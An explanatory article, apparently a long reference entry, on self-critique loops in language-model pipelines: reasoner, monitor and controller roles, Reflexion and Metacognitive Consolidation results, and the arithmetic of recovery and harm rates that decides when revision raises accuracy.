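# Self-critique loops in language model pipelines: when flagging errors and restarting improves answers, and when it fails

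## What is a loop of reasoner, monitor and controller?

A self-critique loop checks a large language model's answer before the user gets it. One call to the model produces an answer, a second step looks for mistakes, and a third decides whether to accept the answer, correct it or have the model start again. Developers build these loops for mathematics, programming and agents that act over many steps, because checking sometimes catches mistakes in those tasks. Checking can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and most research on these loops concerns the balance between mistakes caught and correct answers lost.

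### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Two runs on the same question can differ because one unlikely token early on changes the text the model uses to compute everything after it.

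For hard questions, the prompt usually asks the model to write out its reasoning step by step before the final answer, a technique known as chain of thought. This helps because each intermediate result becomes part of the text the model works from. Wrong results stay in that text too, and later steps build on them. In a loop, the monitor can also check the written steps for errors.

Variation between runs is useful only if some of the runs are right. Majority voting, in which the program samples several independent answers and returns the most common one, relies on this variation. But some errors recur in every run. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) gave agents repeated tries at 100 questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. At a temperature of 0.7, the agents without feedback never solved a question on a later try if they had failed it on the first.

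A pipeline is an ordinary program that makes several model calls and passes text between them. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to include both the problem and the reasoning in the prompt for a checking call. For a new attempt to build on the last one, the program also has to include some information about the earlier attempt in the new prompt.

### The three roles

The *reasoner* is the call that produces a candidate answer and the reasoning behind it. The *monitor* checks that candidate and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether it contains an error, often identifying the first bad step. A verdict that the answer is wrong is called an *error flag*. The *controller* uses the monitor's report to decide what happens next.

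If the controller accepts the reasoner's answer, the loop ends with that answer. The controller can also *patch* the answer, correcting it directly and ending the loop. In a *restart*, it discards the attempt and has the reasoner solve the problem again, with or without advice. Some designs can *backtrack*, returning to the last step that seems sound and regenerating the rest. Designers cap the number of passes because a monitor might keep flagging errors indefinitely. The record of answers, reports and actions for one problem is its *trace*.

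Suppose a gardener plants a tree every 5 metres along a 40-metre path, with a tree at each end. How many trees does the gardener need? The answer is 9, because the path has 8 gaps and there is one more tree than there are gaps.

The reasoner divides 40 by 5 and answers 8. The monitor reads the steps and flags an error, because the division counts gaps and the question asks for trees. The controller orders a restart and advises the reasoner to sketch the row and count both ends. The reasoner starts again, finds 8 gaps, adds the tree at the start and answers 9. The monitor finds nothing wrong, and the controller accepts the answer. A controller that patched the answer instead of restarting would have written 9 itself after the flag and avoided the extra calls. Real traces look much like this. *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Metacognitive Consolidation,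 a system built around these three roles. In one of its traces, the reasoner answered a geometry question with 7, the monitor flagged step 4, the controller ordered a restart, and the next attempt gave the correct answer, 14/3.

Suppose the loop runs on the gardener's trees again, and this time the reasoner first gives the right answer, 9. The monitor is also a language model sampling text, and on this run it flags an error on the grounds that 40 divided by 5 is 8 and the extra tree has no justification. This is a *false alarm*, an error flag on a right answer. The controller restarts the reasoner with advice to use only the quantities in the problem, and the reasoner answers 8. The monitor finds the division correct and raises no flag, so the controller accepts 8, which is wrong.

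The traces of this failure and of the success both show one flag, one restart and one clean acceptance, so only someone who already knows the answer can tell them apart. Experimenters have the correct answer, which they call an *oracle label*, but a loop in use runs without one.

### Where the idea comes from

The terms "monitoring" and "control" come from psychology. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) wanted to explain how people direct their own learning, such as how a student decides what to study and when to stop. They divided mental processes into an object level, which learns and remembers, and a meta-level, which keeps an up-to-date model of the object level and steers it. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow down to the object level. They compared the two to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Speaking doesn't tell you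 what is happening at the other end, so control needs a separate channel for monitoring. The underlying feedback loop is older. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on metacognition traces it to the "test-operate-test-exit" cycle, in which a system compares its state with its goal, acts on any discrepancy and tests again until none is left.

Nelson and Narens recognized that people often monitor themselves inaccurately. In one experiment they describe, participants were told to study each item until they were sure they could recall all of them, but they then recalled 49 percent. Nelson and Narens argued that introspection matters even when it is wrong, because people act on it. Similarly, a pipeline's controller responds to false alarms the same way it responds to real ones.

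Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extended the framework from memory to reasoning and problem solving. They likened monitoring to a thermostat, which tracks the temperature and can switch the furnace on or off. The first answer that comes to mind arrives with what they call a feeling of rightness. The stronger this feeling, the less time people spend rethinking and the less often they change their answer. But answers that come quickly feel right even when they are wrong. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. Even so, in experiments with puzzles of this kind, people reported a stronger feeling of error after wrong answers than after right ones. It was still an open question when Ackerman and Thompson wrote whether that feeling makes anyone reconsider.

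Zhuang and colleagues cite this work as the motivation for their three roles, but the parallel is fairly loose. A person's feeling of rightness mostly arises involuntarily, along with the answer, whereas a pipeline's monitor runs because a programmer added it. The monitor also reads the written steps, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two designs from 2023 brought the loop into wide use. In Self-Refine, as *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it, a model writes a draft, criticises it in words and then rewrites it in response. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the output stops improving. The same model performs every step, without additional training. Self-Refine has hardly any controller, since every round leads to a revision and only the stopping rule can prevent another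 round. Rewriting differs from a restart because it works from the existing draft, and from a patch because the loop can continue afterwards.

Reflexion restarts a task after a failed attempt. An "actor" attempts the task and an "evaluator" scores the attempt. If it fails, another model call reads the attempt and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong. The program stores the note, resets the task and runs the actor again with the note in its prompt. To keep prompts short, the program keeps at most three notes, and only one for programming tasks.

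In one simulated household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, then went to desk 2 and tried in vain to use the lamp, which was on desk 1. Its note recorded where the lamp was, and on the next attempt the agent took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. Over 12 trials, Shinn and colleagues' agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks. A version that restarted on the same signal but wrote no notes stopped improving between trials 6 and 7, so the notes helped more than retrying alone. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) implements the same design, with the same limit of three notes.

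The two designs differ most in what judges an answer, which in Reflexion varies by task.

| Design and task | Source of the verdict | What enters from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The model's own written critique | Nothing |
| Reflexion, household tasks | A hand-written rule (the same action and response for more than 3 cycles, or more than 30 actions), or a model's judgement | The responses of the simulated household |
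| Reflexion, Wikipedia questions | An exact match with the correct answer | The correct answer, as a pass or fail |
| Reflexion, programming | Up to six tests that the model writes and the program runs | The results of running the code |

On the Wikipedia questions, Reflexion raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for an agent that already had the relevant passages in its prompt. The agent never saw the correct answers, but the pass-or-fail signal was based on them, so the loop retried only wrong answers. This oracle label makes false alarms, which would put right answers at risk, almost impossible. The result shows that a model can often repair an answer once it is told that the answer is wrong, but not how well the loop would work if it had to detect errors itself.

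### Feedback from inside and outside

In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) described correction as involving a language model, a critic and a refiner, which they likened to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. They also distinguished feedback that the model gives itself from feedback that comes from other trained models, tools, knowledge sources or evaluation metrics, a distinction the later literature relies on. Revision by the same model with no new information from tools, people or other models is now called *intrinsic self-correction*. Self-Refine is the standard example. *External feedback* is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a proof checker's output or a search result.

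Reflexion's programming loop combines the model's own judgment with an outside check. The model writes the tests, and it can get them wrong, but an interpreter or compiler runs the code and the model doesn't control the result. Shinn and colleagues tested the loop on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent, and the full loop solved 68 percent. When they removed the tests and left the model to reflect on its code unaided, it solved only 52 percent, fewer than with no loop. They think the agent could not tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing and made it worse. The drop from 60 to 52 percent is only four programs, too few to carry much weight alone, but it is an experimental example of the failure described earlier with the gardener's trees.

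Despite that risk, one model often plays all three roles, largely because this is convenient. A change of prompt turns a reasoner into a monitor, with nothing to train and no second system to maintain, and the monitor can comment on any task the model can read. Another reason is the hope that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is true for some problems. Confirming that a number solves an equation takes one substitution, while finding the number may take a page. For other problems, checking means doing the whole problem again, and a model that confuses gaps with trees when it solves may well confuse them when it checks.

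### Four rates

Two of the terms needed to judge a loop describe only the monitor. *Recall* is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of right answers that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall and zero specificity, and one that flags nothing has the reverse.

The other two describe how a further pass changes the answers. The *recovery rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that the pass makes right, and the *harm rate* is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. The recovery rate can be low even with a good monitor, because the reasoner may make another mistake after a correct flag. A false alarm does not always do harm, because the reasoner may restart and reach the same right answer. Whether accuracy rises depends on both rates and on how many answers were right to begin with.

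Published figures often look like recall or specificity but measure something else. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80 to 91 percent on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, but lowered it from 80 to 77 percent on MBPP, another such set. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the self-written tests. Of the programs that passed them, about 16 percent were wrong on MBPP and about 1 percent on HumanEval. Of the MBPP programs that failed them, 59 percent were right. These figures give the share of verdicts that were mistaken, whereas recall is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. The two kinds of measure can differ widely. If nearly every answer is right to begin with, even a monitor with high specificity will raise most of its flags on right answers, because there are so few wrong ones to flag.

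## How does one such loop work, and what did each part add?

Metacognitive Consolidation, the source of the geometry trace described earlier, is a useful example because Zhuang and colleagues published its prompts and tested it with some parts removed. An inner loop uses a reasoner, a monitor and a controller to work on one problem, and an outer memory turns finished traces into advice for later problems. The same language model plays every role. Its weights never change, so anything the system learns has to reach the model through a prompt.

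### One pass through the inner loop

Each pass makes three calls in a fixed order.

| Role | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | The problem, and the controller's advice if there was an earlier attempt | Written steps and a final answer |
| Monitor | The problem, the steps and the answer | An explanation, followed by a verdict (yes or no), the number of the faulty step and one sentence on what is wrong |
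| Controller | The problem, the steps, the answer and the monitor's report | An action, a short justification, and either a final answer or advice |

The monitor's prompt specifies mistakes "that could affect the final answer", so a harmless slip shouldn't raise a flag. It also puts the explanation before the verdict, so the verdict depends on whatever critique the model has just written.

The controller accepts an answer if its reasoning has no meaningful issues, patches minor issues, and orders a restart for major ones. When it orders a restart, its prompt allows it to give only a one-sentence plan, not a solution. The plan can't copy any intermediate expression from the failed attempt, presumably to keep a wrong result from carrying over into the next one.

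The prompt doesn't require the controller to follow the monitor's flag. The controller reads the reasoner's steps as well as the monitor's report, so it can accept an answer that the monitor flagged or restart after one that the monitor passed. The monitor's recall and specificity alone therefore don't determine what happens to an answer.

A patch ends the loop without another check by the monitor, so the controller's mistakes reach the user. If the controller keeps ordering restarts, the loop stops after a fixed number of attempts; Zhuang and colleagues favour three. The controller's last action is then usually to order a restart that never happens. Because a restart leaves the controller's answer field empty, the system presumably returns the reasoner's last answer, which the controller has just rejected.

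The geometry trace shows how much the advice can contain. Two radii of a circle meet at a right angle, each radius is 14 inches long, and two semicircles that touch each other stand on them. The question asks for the radius of the smaller semicircle. On the first attempt the reasoner assumed without justification that certain lengths were equal, and answered 7. The monitor objected that the equation in step 4 ignored where the semicircles sit and touch. The controller advised the reasoner to redefine the centres and to use the fact that the distance between them equals the sum of the two radii. The reasoner then placed one centre at (7, 0) and the other at (0, 14 − r), which gives

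7² + (14 − r)² = (7 + r)²

The squares cancel, leaving 196 = 42r, so r is 14/3. The advice contained no numbers, but it supplied the one relation that the solution depends on. The controller had to solve much of the problem to write that advice. Successes of this kind may result as much from a second attempt at the problem, by the controller, as from the monitor detecting an error.

### How the memory turns traces into advice

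The system works through a benchmark in batches of about a tenth of the problems, or 50 for MATH-500. The first batch runs on the plain prompts. After each problem, a short program condenses the trace into a record of how many attempts the problem took and what each role did. The program also adds quality tags, one of which comes from the answer key, although no model call receives the correct answer itself.

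At the end of a batch, the program keeps records only of problems where the controller accepted the first attempt and problems where it still ordered a restart after the last allowed attempt. This leaves out every case in which a restart worked, including the geometry problem. That seems strange for a system meant to learn how to recover from errors.

The model then writes separate lessons for each role from the selected records. A reasoner's lesson describes the type of problem and gives a short recipe, some checks, a worked fragment and a mistake to avoid. A monitor's lesson lists warning signs and where to look first, and a controller's lesson links signals to actions. Some lessons are specific, such as using a series expansion to isolate the residue in a contour integral, while others are as general as adding a numerical check before the final answer. In a further call, the model merges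 recent lessons into a long-term list of exactly six one-sentence rules per role. It may add at most two rules at a time, and the rules may not contain numbers or examples.

When the next problem arrives, the system finds the three lessons from the last three batches that are most similar to it. It measures similarity by the angle between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the problem and each lesson. Another model call takes the problem, the six rules and the three lessons, and writes a note of at most six short points for the reasoner. The monitor and the controller get similar notes.

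In one of Zhuang and colleagues' examples, each number in a sequence depends on the previous four, and the task is to add the 531st, 753rd and 975th terms. With the plain prompt, the reasoner got the fifth term wrong, writing 67 instead of 267. It then guessed that the sequence repeats every 12 terms and answered 294. Given a note to look for a repeating pattern and verify its values, it found the correct period of 10 and the correct sum, 898. This is weak evidence that the note helped, because the failure began with an arithmetic slip that another run without the note might have avoided.

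The note makes the memory harder to evaluate because the call that writes it also reads the problem. Planning an approach before solving might improve a model's answers even without any lessons. Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the notes were relevant, and it found useful operations or checks specific to the problem in about 91 percent of the reasoner's notes. But a planner with an empty memory could also write a relevant note. The ablation doesn't include a version with an empty memory, although it would have been easy to run because the prompt for the note allows the rules and lessons to be blank.

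### Results and token use

Zhuang and colleagues ran experiments on MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems), GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems), TheoremQA (800 questions that require applying a theorem) and 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They used four models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged three runs. The full system had the highest accuracy in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

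The gains varied widely. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 95.58 percent on GSM8K by itself and 97.17 with the full system. On the Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini went from 7.67 to 88.67 percent, while the best competing method reached 41.33. A monitor should be most useful on puzzles like these, because a solution is much easier to check than to find. But the ablation doesn't include the Game of 24, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from checking and how much from the memory.

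The system also generated less text than majority voting over five samples. On MATH-500 with GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 1,631 tokens per problem and scored 85.13 percent, while voting averaged 3,200 tokens and scored 78.93 percent. The reasoner alone averaged 625 tokens. With Qwen3-8B, the system averaged 1,582 tokens and voting averaged 4,199. But these counts exclude the text that the model reads, and a loop reads far more than voting does, because every monitor call takes in a complete solution and every controller call takes in the solution and the report.

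### Separating the loop from the memory

For the ablation, Zhuang and colleagues ran five versions of the system on two benchmarks with two models. The last two rows of the table show competing methods from their main experiment. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini, MATH-500 | GPT-4o-mini, TheoremQA | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
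| Reasoner alone | 72.67 | 44.04 | 84.40 | 54.33 |
| Reasoner with memory | 80.47 | 50.46 | 90.80 | 59.79 |
| Reasoner, monitor and controller | 79.20 | 47.38 | 91.33 | 59.62 |
| The same three with a simpler memory | 82.80 | 51.75 | 92.60 | 62.21 |
| Full system | 85.13 | 55.96 | 93.07 | 64.88 |
| Majority voting, five samples | 78.93 | 46.92 | 87.93 | 55.25 |
| Meta-prompting | 75.73 | 44.62 | 91.93 | 61.29 |

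Subtracting one row from another gives the contribution of each part, in percentage points. The answer depends on what was already in place.

| Part added | GPT-4o-mini, MATH-500 | GPT-4o-mini, TheoremQA | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and controller, no memory | 6.5 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Monitor and controller, memory already present | 4.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
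| Memory, no monitor or controller | 7.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Memory, monitor and controller already present | 5.9 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

Both parts helped in every column. A reasoner with memory and no checking did about as well as a loop that checked every answer but had no memory. It scored higher with GPT-4o-mini on both benchmarks and about the same with Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, each part added more than 6 points alone, but together they added less than 9, probably because they fixed many of the same problems. The headline improvement from 72.67 to 85.13 includes the effect of memory, so the gain without memory is a better measure of what self-critique can do.

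That gain looks modest when the loop is compared with simpler methods. With GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500, the loop without memory scored 79.20 percent and voting scored 78.93, a difference of one or two problems in 500. On TheoremQA the gap was also under half a point. With Qwen3-8B the loop beat voting by 3.4 and 4.4 points, but lost on both benchmarks to meta-prompting, a method in which one copy of the model writes instructions for "expert" copies that see only those instructions. The full system beat meta-prompting clearly on TheoremQA, but by only 1.1 points on MATH-500, where each score had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. With GPT-4o-mini, meta-prompting did worse than voting, so the ranking of these methods depends on the model. The ablation doesn't give margins of error or token counts, so it doesn't show how the loop without memory compares with voting when both use the same number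 of tokens.

Even the gain without memory can't be credited to error detection alone, because Zhuang and colleagues always added the monitor and the controller together, and the controller can solve a problem itself by patching. A controller that read the solution without a monitor's report might have scored just as well. They also don't give recovery or harm rates, so the 6.5-point rise on MATH-500, about 33 more correct answers, could mean 33 recovered and none lost, or 60 recovered and 27 lost. In the second case, a designer would work on reducing false alarms.

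Formatting might also account for some of the rise. The experimenters counted an answer as wrong if their program could not find it in the expected place. The loop gives the model more chances to put the answer there, because the controller writes it out again.

The descriptions of both partial versions also have gaps. The memory normally selects its records by the controller's actions, and Zhuang and colleagues don't explain how it selects them when the reasoner works without a controller. In the loop without memory, it is unclear whether the reasoner received the controller's advice. In the formal description, the advice goes back to the reasoner after every restart, but the published prompt for a reasoner without lessons has a slot only for the problem. The slot for feedback is in the memory's note-writing prompt. If the experimenters used the prompts exactly as published, a restart without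 memory was another independent attempt.

### Repeated passes over the same problems

The claim that the system improves with experience rests mainly on a further experiment, in which Zhuang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini through MATH-500 five times, keeping the memory from one pass to the next. Accuracy rose from about 84 to 88 percent, and the share of restart actions fell from 33.1 to 30.8 percent.

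All five passes used the same 500 problems, so the experiment can't show whether the system would do better on new ones. Lessons can contain numbers and worked fragments from a problem, but the system retrieves lessons only from the last three batches, and each pass has ten. If the problems stayed in the same order, a problem's own lesson had expired by the time the problem came up again. The long-term rules do carry over from pass to pass, however, and they derive partly from results tagged using the answer key. A fair test would freeze the memory after each pass and measure accuracy on problems the system had never seen.

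The fall in restarts is small, and its cause is uncertain. The reasoner may have been making fewer mistakes, which would fit the rise in accuracy. But the memory rewrites the prompts of all three roles, so the monitor may have flagged errors less readily, or the controller may have chosen patches over restarts more often. Either change would cut restarts even if the reasoner had not improved. Telling these explanations apart would require the monitor's recall and specificity on each pass. Nearly a third of actions were still restarts at the end, so the memory had replaced little of the loop's work.

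Shuffling the problems changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points in each of four tests, so the results don't seem to depend on a lucky order. Zhuang and colleagues also started the system on one benchmark with the long-term rules from another, and let it keep learning. Rules from GSM8K raised TheoremQA accuracy from 55.96 to 57.00 percent, but in the other three pairings accuracy was between 0.6 and 1.5 points lower than with a fresh start. If the rules captured a broad skill at reasoning, they should have helped more consistently. Zhuang and colleagues treat learning within a single task as the main use of the system.

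### How far the results carry over to newer models

The four models were small or old by the time the study appeared in 2026, and the experimenters turned off Qwen3-8B's "thinking mode", in which the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. The model's own documentation, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives its MATH-500 score as 87.4 percent with thinking off and 97.4 percent with it on. The full loop with memory raised the same model's score from 84.40 to 93.07 percent. The two studies used different prompts and settings, so small differences mean little, but turning on thinking mode appears to have raised the score at least as much as the full loop did. A score of 97.4 percent also leaves hardly any room for a loop to improve on this benchmark.

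Yang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini scores 78.2 percent on MATH-500, 5.5 points above the reasoner-only score in the ablation. That gap is nearly as large as the gain from adding the monitor and controller, so a better prompt for the reasoner, or more lenient extraction of its answers, might have produced much of the same improvement without a loop.

Similar loops can still help stronger models on harder questions. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built one around Claude Sonnet 4.6 and raised its accuracy from 48.3 to 56.9 percent over 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. The loop uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to try again. On each new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers and the doubts about them but not its earlier reasoning, so that it doesn't repeat the same reasoning.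 The system has no memory across problems, so none of the gain comes from accumulated lessons, though the researchers fitted its decision rule beforehand on 100 separate problems with known answers. The average cost rose from $0.29 to $0.78 per question.

The evidence on memory with newer models is more mixed. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems that store lessons from earlier tasks. One of them, ReasoningBank, raised Kimi-K2.5's first-attempt success rate from 49.8 to 56.7 percent on a test of long conversations. On a set of hard general reasoning problems, it lowered the model's success rate from 39.7 to 15.6 percent. Zhao and colleagues' own system learns when to leave the lessons out of the prompt. With that system, Kimi-K2.5 solved about 48 percent of the reasoning problems on the first attempt.

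## When does another pass raise accuracy?

Let A be the accuracy before a further pass, r the recovery rate and h the harm rate. The wrong answers make up 1 − A of the total, and the pass repairs a share r of them. The right answers make up A, and it spoils a share h of those. The change in accuracy is therefore

(1 − A) × r − A × h

This is arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any set of answers if the scoring rule is the same before and after the pass. It becomes a prediction only when r and h are measured on one set of problems and applied to another.

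### The same rates at different starting points

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the 1,319 word problems in GSM8K and then revise its answers once.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

The revision corrected 381 of 1,089 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0 percent, and spoiled 44 of 230 right ones, a harm rate of 19.1 percent. The number of right answers rose from 230 to 567, which raised accuracy by about 25.5 percentage points. The revision spoiled few answers overall because few were right to begin with.

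If the model had started at 80 percent accuracy with the same two rates, the pass would have gained 0.20 × 35.0 = 7.0 points and lost 0.80 × 19.1 = 15.3 points, lowering accuracy by about 8 points. Gains and losses cancel when r/h equals A/(1 − A), where A is the starting accuracy. Here r/h is 1.83, so the break-even point is near 65 percent accuracy. That figure is rough, because Zhang's 95 percent interval for the harm rate runs from 14.2 to 24.3 percent, which alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 59 to 71 percent.

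A real model that starts near 80 percent may have quite different rates. In the same tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started at 79.5 percent and gained 6.5 points, because it recovered 48.1 percent of its wrong answers and turned only 4.2 percent of its right ones wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's starting accuracy of 17.4 percent is suspiciously low, since Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, measured 71.8 percent for the related Llama 3.2 on 1,319 GSM8K problems. Zhang counted missing answers as wrong, so some of the 381 recoveries may be answers the scoring program could read only the second time.

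Reitich points out that the break-even ratio, A/(1 − A), rises from 3 at 75 percent accuracy to 19 at 95 percent. At 95 percent, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, lowers accuracy even if the pass corrects every wrong answer. A loop that raised one model's accuracy can therefore lower that of a more accurate successor with the same recovery and harm rates.

Even when a study reports only the accuracy before and after revision, those totals can limit the range of how many right answers the revision spoiled. Reitich reanalysed a test in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 answers right at first and 183 after revising its work. Only 9 answers were wrong at the start, so the revision corrected between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. The harm rate was therefore between 4.2 and 8.9 percent of the initially right answers, while the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 0 to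 100 percent of the initially wrong ones.

### Repeated passes

Now suppose that r and h stay the same on every pass. Each answer moves between two states, right and wrong, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Mathematicians call this a two-state Markov chain. A right answer stays right with probability 1 − h, and a wrong one becomes right with probability r, so

next accuracy = A × (1 − h) + (1 − A) × r

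Accuracy stops changing when the losses, A × h, equal the gains, (1 − A) × r. That happens at

limit = r / (r + h)

Each pass multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − r − h. After n passes, accuracy is

limit − (1 − r − h)ⁿ × (limit − starting accuracy)

With Llama-3.1-8B's rates, accuracy approaches the break-even point of 64.6 percent, and each pass leaves about 46 percent of the remaining distance to it. The table shows percentages extrapolated from Zhang's single revision.

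| Passes | Starting at 17.4 | Starting at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 71.7 |
| 2 | 54.7 | 67.9 |
| 3 | 60.1 | 66.1 |
| Limit | 64.6 | 64.6 |

A pass raises accuracy only while accuracy, A, is below r/(r + h), or equivalently while r/h exceeds A/(1 − A). The loop approaches this limit from any starting accuracy, so a loop that starts above it loses accuracy on every pass.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it with eight models and eight benchmarks. Their prompt only repeated the question after the model's previous answer. They estimated the rates from one round of revision, and the predicted curve closely matched the accuracy measured over five rounds. When they varied the starting accuracy, accuracy converged to the same level each time.

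The same paper also tests the case where an oracle label prevents the loop from revising right answers. The harm rate is then zero, so accuracy should approach 100 percent with repeated passes if the recovery rate is above zero. In the test, it did climb to 100 percent. Reflexion also had an oracle label on the Wikipedia questions.

The fixed rates are more plausible in this setup than in many others, because Yang and colleagues put only the latest answer into each new prompt. Reflexion carries notes forward from earlier attempts, so its chance of success on the fourth try may depend on what happened on the first three.

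### Harm rates in recent models

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) used the same two-state model to derive a rule that a language model should keep revising its answers only while r/h exceeds A/(1 − A). They tested seven models on GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH, and StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

Self-correction raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, left o4-mini's unchanged, and lowered that of GPT-5 and four other models. These results cover eight models, although the abstract gives the total as seven. The harm rate, which is the share of right answers that self-correction made wrong, was below about 0.5 percent for the models that avoided a loss and above it for the others. Claude Opus 4.6's harm rate was about 0.2 percent.

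The low cutoff that Liu and Meng found probably reflects high starting accuracy and few recoveries. A model with 95 percent accuracy and a recovery rate of 10 percent, for example, breaks even at a harm rate of about 0.53 percent. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points despite a much higher harm rate of 19.1 percent. There's no reason to expect the same cutoff for a weaker model or for harder problems.

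A "verify-first" prompt has the model check its answer before revising it. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini's harm rate fell from 2 percent to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The prompt made little difference to models that were already below the boundary.

A harm rate of 2 percent can't lower accuracy by more than 2 points in one round, so the 6.2-point loss presumably built up over several. The study, which also appeared as *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, defines both rates round by round. With no harm, the change in accuracy consists entirely of recoveries, so a gain of 0.2 points means that GPT-4o-mini corrected almost no answers. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can stop self-correction from doing damage, but that real improvement probably takes training.

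Changes to the prompt can also raise the harm rate. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and 28 of them failed afterward. When the prompt also included material written by another model, Mistral, 100 failed. The harm rate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the problems, and a developer who changes any of these has to measure it again.

### How much depends on the monitor

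If the loop leaves unflagged answers alone, each rate is the product of two others:

r = recall × chance that revising a flagged wrong answer fixes it

h = (1 − specificity) × chance that revising a flagged right answer breaks it

If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, a monitor with 60 percent recall and 90 percent specificity flags 120 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the right ones. If revision then fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and breaks 30 percent of the flagged right ones, it fixes 60 and breaks 24. Accuracy rises by 36 answers, or 3.6 percentage points.

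Suppose a developer sets the monitor to flag answers more readily, which raises recall to 90 percent and lowers specificity to 70 percent. Revision then fixes 90 wrong answers and makes 72 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 18. That is half the previous gain, even though the monitor catches 50 percent more errors.

In Metacognitive Consolidation, where the controller can overrule the monitor, the recall and specificity that count are those of the controller's final decision.

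*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) applied the same split to a loop that checks a model's chemical claims against databases. Initially, 22 percent of the models' molecular formulas were wrong. The loop flagged 82 percent of these and fixed 97 percent of those it flagged. These rates predict that 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5 percent, would still be wrong, and the measured figure was 4 percent. The match mainly confirms that the accounting works, since the rates came from the same experiment. The calculation also omits any harm from false alarms, and including it could only have raised the predicted error.

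The chance of a successful fix stayed between 80 and 97 percent across different kinds of claim, while recall, the share of errors detected, ranged from 19 to 94 percent. Polat and colleagues therefore call detection the bottleneck. For formation energies, which measure how stable a compound is relative to its elements, they added a second detector that flagged an answer when repeated samples disagreed. This raised recall from 19 to about 94 percent, but accuracy stayed flat or fell.

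The formulas account for both causes of this failure. The new detector wrongly flagged 94 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's correct formation energies. It also gave the model no reference value, and only 46 percent of the answers the model regenerated after a flag were correct.

### Restarting until the monitor accepts

A restart without advice is a special case, because the new attempt doesn't depend on the old one. It is right with the same probability, p, whether it replaces a right answer or a wrong one. Let t be the monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate, which is 1 − specificity. The recovery rate is then t × p, and the harm rate is f × (1 − p). Starting from accuracy p, one round of checking and restarting changes accuracy by

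(1 − p) × t × p − p × f × (1 − p) = p × (1 − p) × (t − f)

Another pass raises accuracy whenever the monitor flags a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, even if the difference is small. The reasoner's starting accuracy affects how much accuracy changes, but not whether it rises or falls. A highly accurate reasoner has many right answers that the monitor could flag by mistake, but it usually gets them right again when it restarts.

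Now let the loop restart until the monitor accepts an answer. Each attempt is right and accepted with probability p(1 − f), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − t). In all other cases the loop restarts and faces the same odds again. Final accuracy is therefore the share of accepted answers that are right:

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − t)]

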